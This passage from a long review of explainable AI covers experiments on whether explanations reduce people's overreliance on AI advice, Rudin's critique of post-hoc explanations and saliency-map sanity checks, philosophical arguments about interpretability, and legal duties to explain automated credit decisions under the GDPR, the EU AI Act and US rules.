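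Poor explanations do not seem to be the cause. When one of the researchers replaced the computer's highlights with convincing phrases picked by hand, accuracy did not improve significantly. People wrote all the arguments for the law-school questions, including those for wrong answers. But the comparison was demanding, because a confidence score already warns users when the AI is likely to be wrong. An explanation might do more for people without that warning.

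### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people rarely study each explanation, because that takes effort. People instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, and the mere presence of explanations can improve that impression. If so, changing the content of explanations will not help much. Buçinca and colleagues instead tried cognitive forcing, a method from medicine that interrupts quick judgements, for example with a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis.

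Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then replace it with something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrate. A simulated AI found the right ingredient 75% of the time. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and gave figures for each suggested replacement. In the three forcing designs, people had to decide before they saw the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

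The table shows the results for finding the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice and explanation | The same, with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but on meals where the AI was wrong, people using them still did far worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the designs must also have led people to reject some good advice.

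The AI's mistakes were visible in its explanations. It made mistakes when it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, so its list left out the item participants were looking for. Most people didn't notice the omission, although the task required no special knowledge and anyone could have spotted it by comparing the list with the photograph.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the simple ones. Those who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more from the forcing designs. However, no group saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment shows the effect of forcing but not whether the explanations themselves increased overreliance.

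### Clinicians and biased models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians advice from deliberately biased models. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. They read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The study randomly assigned 226 participants to see explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 to see no explanations. The explanations were images that highlighted what the model had relied on.

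Diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with an ordinary model and explanations than without AI. Jabbour and colleagues found that it was 11.3 points lower with a biased model and no explanations. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports a drop of 9.1 points for biased models with explanations. The explanations therefore recovered about 2 points at most, and Jabbour and colleagues concluded that they did not mitigate the harm.

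The explanations did contain signs of the bias. The University of Michigan, where several of the researchers worked, reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians know that weak bones do not cause pneumonia, but a highlighted bone does not show the model's rule, for instance that it treats old age as a sign of disease. Clinicians had to infer that rule and then conclude that the advice was worthless. The students who noticed the snow behind the wolves made a similar inference, but they had studied machine learning.

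### What the pooled results show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations; 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either figure:

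| | Results | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 142 | 0.62 | −0.25 |
| Without explanations | 228 | 0.65 | −0.21 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to give explanations less attention. But the comparison is between experiments that also differed in tasks, participants and AI systems, and it treats all explanations as one category. If a few kinds help and the rest do nothing or do harm, the average could easily be close to zero.

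A much stronger factor was whether people or the AI did better alone. Working together improved on people's performance when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but fell short of the AI's when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified 81% of birds correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When the same design was used for detecting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore advice. If that is true, the people who most need explanations to recognize the AI's mistakes are the least able to use them.

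*AutoAnalysis*, an update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (*p* = 0.002). The researchers describe these comparisons as exploratory and report the association only for gains over people alone. The result does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding on explanations, because an explanation can produce such gains just by making people agree more often with an AI that is better than they are, as in the invented example of the AI that was right 90% of the time.

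### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

Overreliance can be a reasonable choice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of being right. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For instance, someone guessing the calories in a meal might get an estimate for each ingredient, but judging those estimates is no easier than judging the whole meal. People in that position will often accept the advice without checking it.

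On this theory, an explanation should reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this by asking 731 people to solve mazes with four exits, only one of which could be reached. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time in most of the studies. Its explanation was a highlighted path through the maze, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

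| What the researchers varied | What happened |
|---|---|
| The size of the maze | The path reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 × 50 squares, but not in those of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 |
| The form of the explanation | Directions in words ("left, up, right…") led to more overreliance than a highlighted path, and did no better than advice alone |
| How obvious the mistake was | When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants accepted wrong advice |
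| The reward for each correct answer | People overrelied less for 50 cents than for 1 cent |

In a final study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to read and on explanations of harder mazes. These results fit DARPA's finding that explanations help only if the task is hard enough for users to need them. The written and highlighted explanations both contained every step of the same path, but the written version took too much effort to follow.

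*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. It compares the maze to a well-known class of computer science problems that are hard to solve but whose solutions are quick to check. An AI can do the slow search and a person can check the result, even if the AI is usually less accurate than the person.

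Fok and Weld's review lists 29 combinations of study and task. In 24 of them, the explanations did not let people verify the answer, and none of the 24 showed complementary performance that the researchers could credit to the explanation. In the other five, which included mazes and trivia questions, people could verify the answer, and humans and AI together did better than either alone. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted published studies whose results they could already see, which is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, like those about the mazes.

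Few decisions can be checked as easily as a path through a maze. A judge can't use a list of important factors to verify a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, because the answer depends on events that have not happened yet. Even when the answer already exists, an AI can give a convincing explanation for a wrong one. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that opens with praise for the special effects and ends in disappointment. The AI highlights the praise and calls the review positive. The highlights may accurately show what the AI relied on, but only someone who reads the rest of the review will discover the mistake, and by then they have done the task themselves. A bad explanation can also lead someone to reject a right answer.

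Under the theory, faithfulness matters less for a single decision. A path that leads out of the maze is useful even if the AI found the exit in some other way, but an engineer who wants to know how the AI will behave in other mazes needs a faithful account. Even a faithful explanation may help people verify the wrong thing. People who saw the whole house-price formula could check the model's arithmetic, but that did not tell them whether the price was sensible.

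### When the missing step is the wrong one

Users can check only the steps they can see or work out for themselves, so an omission does more harm when the missing steps are hard to work out. Fok and Weld expect an explanation that shows 90% of a path through a maze to help nearly as well as the full path, because the user can easily find the rest. But if the question is which of three exits is closest, showing the path to the recommended exit is not enough, even if every step is correct, because the user also needs the paths to the other two. Fok and Weld did not test these conjectures.

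The position of the gap also matters. Suppose a path has 50 steps, one of them goes through a wall, and the display leaves out five. If the mistake is equally likely to be at any step, the gap will hide it one time in ten. When it does, the user will check the other 45 steps, find nothing wrong and trust the answer more than before. Explanations usually leave out what seems obvious, so they are likely to omit a false assumption that nobody thought to question.

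An omission can also help if it shows where the reasoning fails. In one version of the maze experiment, the highlighted path stopped when it reached a wall. The 16 people who saw this overrelied less than people who got only advice, though not clearly less than those who saw the whole path. A missing premise in a written list of reasons is harder to notice than a broken line on a map because it leaves no visible gap.

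Checking a step also takes background knowledge. Fok and Weld note that even a maze requires the user to know what counts as a valid path. The letter from the invented lender lets an applicant check only whether they missed the payments. With the full rule, they could also redo the calculation and notice if the lender had used the wrong income. To check whether people with that score tend to default, they would still need the data on past borrowers that justifies the rule.

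### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller, whose review of the social sciences had shaped much of the field, proposed that AI systems stop recommending decisions. He compared two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then gives reasons, while Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which they preferred, only three chose Bluster.

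Most explainable AI gives evidence for its own answer and, at best, reasons why the alternatives are worse. A doctor who disagrees gets no help in examining their own diagnosis. Miller proposes "evaluative AI", in which the doctor suggests possible diagnoses and the program presents evidence for and against each. The program makes no recommendation, so the doctor has none to fixate on or follow blindly. Miller draws on research into expert decision-makers, who quickly think of a few likely options and then look for evidence that supports or undermines each.

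This takes time and effort, so Miller recommends it for fairly rare and important decisions where a person is accountable. It would not suit someone who has to sort thousands of images a day.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version based on the weight of evidence, a measure from statistics. In its standard form, the weight that a finding *e* gives to a hypothesis *h* is

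log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

Suppose 60% of patients with an illness have a fever, compared with 20% of other patients. The ratio is 3, and its base-2 logarithm, or weight, is about 1.6, so a fever counts in favour of the illness. If 10% of patients with the illness have a rash, compared with 40% of others, the ratio is a quarter and the weight is −2. The weights of independent findings add up, so a patient with both has a total weight of about −0.4, which counts slightly against the illness.

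In Le and colleagues' experiments, people who saw evidence of this kind made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who got either a recommendation or an explanation without a recommendation. They rejected good suggestions slightly more often than those who got a recommendation. These results are better than most explanations have achieved, but the program still selects which evidence to show. If it showed the patient's fever but not the rash, the doctor would see only support for a diagnosis that the full evidence weighs against.

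Showing both sides does not reliably improve accuracy while the AI's recommendation stays on the screen. Bansal and colleagues tried highlighting words for both possible answers, and also tried doing so only when the AI was unsure. The second approach made people agree with the AI less when it was unsure, but they did not always find the right answer themselves, and accuracy did not rise.

### Tests in medicine and other work, 2024–2026

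Evidence from medicine is growing, but not all of it tests the most important question, whether explanations lead people to follow wrong advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations helped, but the researchers included only cases where the advice was right. Such a study cannot detect overreliance, because more agreement always means more correct answers. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the regions that had influenced the prediction. The improvement from adding the map was not statistically significant.

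Whether explanations help seems to depend on their type and the user's experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a study in which radiologists became more accurate with explanations of features in the image before them than with prototypes illustrating the model's general behaviour. This fits the theory that explanations help people check the AI's output, because a radiologist can look at the feature and judge it. The same paper cites research in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations. However, *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises experiments on skin disease in which explanations made lay people more likely to defer to the AI, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. These findings are compatible, because people who know less have more to gain from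 being persuaded when the AI is right and more to lose when it is wrong.

Two experiments from 2026 looked separately at right and wrong AI advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance (*p* = 0.042). Yet people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used visual puzzles and showed participants the AI's prediction before the explanation. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 33.67% both before and after the explanation. When it was right, accuracy fell slightly, from 64.81% to 62.04%. This suggests that an explanation may not make an answer easy to check, even when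 people could in principle check it against the puzzle in front of them.

Researchers have also tested whether doctors benefit from thinking about a case before they see the AI's advice. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a randomised trial in 2026 compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both improved diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but the trial did not show that doctors using AI in either way did better than the AI alone.

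Giving users a source to check can make them more likely to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model. When the model's answer came with a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong were more likely to adopt correct advice (77%, compared with 34% without one), but physicians who had been right were much less likely to resist incorrect advice (35%, compared with 92%). The answers with and without citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not account for the whole difference. A citation lets a physician check that a source supports the statement, but not whether the statement is the right answer for the patient.

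## Whether a system owes its users an explanation, 2016–2026

Most experiments on decisions involved people who could accept or reject an AI's advice. A borrower whose lender relied on a program, or a prisoner whose parole board did, has no such choice and may need an explanation to object to the decision. These people could be entitled to one even if explanations rarely make decisions more accurate. Since about 2016, computer scientists, philosophers and courts have disagreed about whether such people are entitled to an explanation and how much it may leave out.

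### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. A post-hoc explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If the imitation were perfect, a lender or court could use it instead of the original. If it is imperfect, some explanations are wrong, and the people who receive them cannot tell which.

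The two models can agree at a high rate and still differ on the cases where people would want an explanation. If a lender refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants, a second model that approves everyone agrees with the lender 90% of the time but is wrong about all 100 refusals.

Two models can also produce the same outputs through different calculations. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history, and that ProPublica's formula cannot show otherwise because COMPAS seems to combine its inputs in a more complicated way. A formula that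 includes race might predict the scores well but misdescribe how COMPAS calculates them. Rudin would call such formulas "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

The argument holds against explanations that try to imitate a whole model, but a partial explanation can still be correct. "One fewer missed payment would have brought approval" is exactly true of the invented lender's applicant with an income of 35,000, and it is clearly not meant as a copy of the lender's formula.

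Rudin also objects that partial explanations can omit too much to make sense. In one example, two saliency maps of the same photograph, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", look almost identical. Both show which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct answer, so readers don't see this problem.

Opaque models also hide ordinary mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, which staff enter by hand. If they get 1% of the entries wrong, the chance of at least one error in a person's file is

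1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

COMPAS also doesn't account for how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know the score leaves it out. They could see this if the formula were readable.

### Saliency maps from a scrambled model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known evidence against post-hoc explanations. It tests whether a saliency map would change if the model behind it no longer worked.

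In the first check, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. After each step they made a new map and compared it with the original. In the second, they trained a network on images with random labels, so a handwritten zero might be labelled a seven. Such a network has nothing to learn about the shapes of digits, so a faithful map should not look as if the network had learned them.

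According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed. Many methods produced sensible-looking maps of a zero for a network trained on random labels, although that network could do no better than guess.

Adebayo and colleagues compare the failed methods to edge detection, which outlines the shapes in a picture without any trained model. A map that traces a bird's outline doesn't prove that the network recognised the bird, because the outline may come straight from the photograph. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes this happening with a method that multiplies the output's sensitivity to each pixel by the pixel itself. The bird's outline stayed visible however much of the network the researchers scrambled. Without the multiplication, scrambling the network changed the map a great deal.

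These checks can expose a bad post-hoc method, but some methods pass them, and passing does not prove that a method is good. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports maps that passed both the scrambling check and a second test, in which the researchers deleted the highlighted pixels from the training images and trained new classifiers on what remained. The new classifiers did much worse, so the deleted pixels did contain useful information, but the original classifier could have relied on something else.

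The results therefore support part of Rudin's case. Some popular explanations had almost nothing to do with the model they supposedly explained, and people had accepted them because they looked right.

### What an interpretable model costs

Rudin's alternative is attractive only if interpretable models are accurate enough. DARPA had assumed that more explainable models are generally less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for tables of meaningful facts such as age, income and past convictions. When such data are carefully prepared, simple models often do about as well as complex ones.

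A model with three if–then rules, based on age and past crimes, predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. Other opaque methods did no better. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, from records that included free-text repair tickets and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. On the same data, the methods differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team more, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. After the team corrected these, its most accurate models were simple.

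These are strong examples, though they come from a researcher who specialises in building interpretable models. New arrests are also hard for any method to predict, so a tie on that task may not hold on others. Even a small difference can matter, since one percentage point of accuracy over a million loan decisions is 10,000 decisions.

Images are harder because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin accepts that neural networks brought major gains here, but argues that designers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a recent attempt, an image classifier called HiT that is designed to show the influence of each patch of a picture. Its maps changed greatly when the researchers scrambled its parameters, so the maps depend on the model. But a map of patches has the same limit that Rudin found with the husky and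 the flute, since it shows which parts of the picture the model used but not what it used them as evidence for.

No model that a person can read performs nearly as well on language as the large neural networks that now write, translate and program. Rudin's advice therefore suits credit, parole and many medical records much better than X-rays or text.

Companies may also sell opaque models where a readable one would do. Rudin points out that a firm that charges for each prediction would lose its business if customers could make the predictions themselves with three rules. A product's opacity is therefore weak evidence that the task requires an opaque model.

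People may not understand a model even when it is readable. In the house-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw a model's eight-feature formula were worse at predicting the model's results than people who saw no formula. Even with a simple model, someone has to choose which parts to explain to a refused applicant. The advantage of a readable model is that others can check that choice.

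### Whether tested reliability is enough

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) gives the examples of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century before they understood how it worked, and lithium, whose effect on mood is still not fully understood. These prescriptions were justified by evidence that the drugs helped.

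Relying on a convincing mechanism can even be dangerous. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the late 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. The treatment made sense because irregular heartbeats can kill, but more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo. In London's view, a hospital should ask how accurate an AI system is and how well researchers have tested it. Insisting on an explanation could lead to more deaths if the explainable system made more mistakes.

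Maya Krishnan (2020), also a philosopher, goes further in *Against Interpretability*. She argues that people want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as catching errors or preventing discrimination, and that there may be other ways to achieve them. An auditor who wants to know whether a model treats women worse than men can compare its decisions for the two groups without looking inside the model.

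The comparison with drugs sets a higher standard than many AI systems meet. A drug trial usually measures what happens to patients, while developers often test a model only by counting how many outcomes in old records it predicts. The pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk could easily have passed that test and still been dangerous in use. A doctor who could read the model might have noticed the asthma rule and objected before anyone was harmed.

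London could reply that the hospital should have run a proper trial. That would probably have caught the problem, but conditions keep changing after a trial ends. Unlike the molecule in an aspirin tablet, which is the same in every hospital, a model's inputs depend on how each hospital treats and records its patients. Continued testing finds failures only after some have occurred.

Reliability is also of little use to someone who wants to contest a decision, because it describes a system's performance over many cases. If a lender's model is right 95% of the time, an applicant still needs some way to show that her case is among the other 5%.

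Krishnan's approach gives her part of what she needs. If her file contains another person's missed payments, she can ask for her data and have the error corrected without knowing anything about the model. But if the data are right and the rule is unreasonable, for example because it counts a payment one day late as missed, she has to learn what the rule is before she can object to it.

A parole board that follows a program's advice is responsible for the result, and "the program is usually right" is not a reason for keeping a particular person in prison. The board would have to know what the program took into account to be sure that the grounds were relevant and lawful. Outside auditors can help, but they can only test for problems they have thought of, and Doshi-Velez and Kim argued for explanations because nobody can list every problem.

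The case for relying on tests is good where the outcome is measurable and the people affected all want the same thing, as a patient and a doctor usually do. It is weaker where an institution decides between people with competing claims, because the losers may reasonably dispute the system's goal as well as how often the system achieves it.

### Whether people meet the same standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people. A loan officer cannot list the brain processes behind a refusal, and the reasons the officer gives may be rationalisations. We accept a judge's account in terms of beliefs, aims and evidence. They think roughly this kind of explanation should be enough for machines too, without a full account of their internal workings.

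This argument is persuasive against a demand to see every parameter, but less so against a demand for faithful reasons. People sometimes invent their reasons, as universities did when they attributed discriminatory admissions to "leadership", but that is a human fault and a poor guide for designing machines.

There are also practical reasons to ask more of a program than of a person. A prejudiced loan officer affects the applicants who get that officer, but a faulty model can repeat the same mistake in every branch. People also share much of their background with a human decision-maker, which helps them fill in what an explanation omits. They may fill those gaps incorrectly when a model relies on a pattern no person would have considered.

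A program can often also answer "what if" questions that a person cannot. The invented lender can rerun its formula with one fewer missed payment and report the exact result, but nobody can return a loan officer to the same state of mind and change one fact. If a lender can give a faithful answer with almost no effort, it is a poor excuse for withholding one that human officers cannot do the same.

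### Explanations as simplified scientific models

Rudin's objection that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere would also count against much of physics. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by falsely assuming that its molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. The law still helps people understand why a sealed container can burst in a fire, since the size of the molecules hardly matters for that purpose.

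In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Will Fleisher (2022) argues that post-hoc explanations can work as idealizations. A method such as LIME misrepresents a classifier by treating it as a simple sum. This may let a person see the pattern that matters, so inaccuracy alone does not make the explanation a mere rationalisation.

Fleisher's defence explains how someone can understand a system through an account with steps missing. It also suggests that they will fail to if they don't know when the account's inaccuracies start to matter. The ideal gas law is inaccurate in the same way, but engineers know that it breaks down when a gas is close to turning into a liquid, and they switch to another equation. A person who receives a list of five influential features usually isn't told when the list will mislead them.

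Whether an idealisation is harmless also depends on the question it is used to answer. ProPublica's formula could be a fair summary of how COMPAS scores differed between groups, which matters to anyone worried about unequal treatment, but it was a poor guide to which facts the program used. A saliency map that stays the same after researchers scramble the network cannot answer any question about the network, because the map does not depend on it.

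### What the GDPR requires

The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and it took effect in 2018. It restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

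None of these articles mentions a right to an explanation of a particular decision. That right appears in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding by itself. In *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016), Goodman and Flaxman wrote that the law would create such a right. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), reading the binding articles as requiring only general information about how a system works. Selbst and Powles answered in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision.

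The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of this question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under a 2023 ruling, a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The rules therefore applied to Dun & Bradstreet even though the phone company had made the final choice.

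Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score indicating very good credit, which is hard to reconcile with the phone company's refusal. The Austrian court hearing the case saw clear signs that this information did not match the assessment the phone company had received. If so, Dun & Bradstreet had given CK a simple but unfaithful explanation.

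That court's expert thought CK should get her data, the mathematical formula, the value that the formula assigned to each fact about her, and the ranges within which different data would get the same value. The expert thought the company should also give her a list of the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

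The Court of Justice held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The company has to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company cannot refuse on the ground that its calculations are too complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

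European law therefore requires an explanation to leave out some steps but be faithful in what it includes. Such an explanation could work well for the invented lender. "One fewer missed payment, or 5,000 more in income, would have brought approval" corrects the belief that any missed payment disqualifies an applicant. It would work less well for a model whose inputs interact, because the answer could stop being true if anything else about the applicant changed.

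Some counterfactuals will also be useless as advice. The data on CK may have included her age, sex and address. Learning that an older applicant would have got the contract would not help her get one, but it could help her argue that the refusal was unfair. The Court said the purpose of the right was to let a person contest the decision.

The harder problem is how CK could know that the explanation was true. If the company claims that the necessary information is a trade secret, it must show that information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see. The company cannot rely on a blanket exemption for trade secrets, such as the one in Austrian law. The court or authority can therefore obtain the formula and check the explanation, but this helps CK only if she brings a complaint and they have the expertise to examine the formula.

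Critics doubt that the right is worth much in practice. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), an unsigned blog essay, reports that a Polish legal scholar calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", and that three researchers in Germany found that people cannot use the most popular methods to determine whether a decision was wrong. The second criticism is correct about any explanation that only describes a model, because CK would learn the company's reasons but still need other evidence to show that they were bad.

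The GDPR's provisions still applied in December 2026, but the EU was considering changing them as part of a wider package called the Digital Omnibus. usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that lawmakers expect to agree on the remaining parts in the first half of 2027.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a further right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

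*Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, lists many of the systems covered by Article 86 of the EU AI Act. They include software for assessing credit, sorting job applications, marking students' work and deciding on public benefits. Article 86 is deliberately broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, because it can apply when a person makes the final decision based on the system's output. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so after the 2023 ruling on credit scores it adds less for borrowers than its drafters had expected.

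The start date of Article 86 of the AI Act is uncertain. The Act was due to apply generally from 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the European Union postponed the main rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems used in areas such as credit and employment. However, the amended timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, postpones only three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so under the timetable's wording it has applied since 2 August 2026.

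One of the postponed sections contains the rule that classifies these systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no credit program is legally high-risk until December 2027 and that nobody can yet invoke Article 86. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of systems, which already exists. Until a court or an amendment resolves this, people refused credit in the EU can more safely rely on the GDPR.

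### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used neural networks. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses a completed application has 30 days to send the applicant its reasons or a notice of the right to request them, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. The reasons must be specific, and under the rule, as quoted in the online discussion *Reg B adverse action*, it is not enough to write that an applicant failed to achieve a qualifying score.

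In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular stating that this duty also applies to lenders using complex algorithms, and that a lender may not use an algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The agency withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). It also withdrew a 2023 circular that warned lenders against relying on the agency's sample forms when the listed reasons did not fit (Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules*, 2025).

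Lenders still had to give reasons for refusing people after the CFPB withdrew the circulars. The circulars had interpreted Regulation B, which remained in force, and the CFPB still listed its official commentary on the duty in August 2026. The NCLC, a consumer law centre, notes that the CFPB did not question any of the documents' conclusions in its withdrawal notice. But borrowers have lost a clear official statement that a model's complexity does not excuse lenders from giving reasons.

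A later change affects the alternative that Krishnan favours. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that since 21 July 2026 the regulation no longer supports claims of disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The duty to give reasons is not among the three principal changes. Under this regulation, borrowers can now rely less on an audit that finds unequal results, so the stated reasons for a refusal matter more.

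In November 2026 the advocacy group Better Markets made a similar complaint about AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which oversees national banks. The group objected that the guidance fails to address the risk of unfair lending when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

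From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). The state's Department of Law has adopted rules that extend the definition of financial services to loan servicing and debt collection, as PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports.

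The table shows how much these duties differ, using an invented lender whose applicant has an income of 35,000 and two missed payments. For each rule, it gives an answer that the rule seems to require, if the rule applies.

| Rule | What the lender might tell the applicant | What the applicant still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | The reasons were missed payments and income | How much of a change would have been enough |
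| GDPR, after C-203/22 | One fewer missed payment, or 5,000 more in income, would have brought approval | Whether the lender really applied this rule |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A program calculated the score and an employee relied on it; the main elements were income and missed payments | Possibly the pass mark, since the article does not define "main elements" |
| Colorado's duty to show data | The AI used an income of 35,000 and two missed payments; here is how to correct them | How the program combined the two figures |

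An applicant whose real income is 45,000 would spot the mistake immediately from the Colorado notice but might never suspect it from the first letter. If the applicant's data are correct, they would learn the most from the counterfactual.

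## Explanations written by language models, 2022–2026

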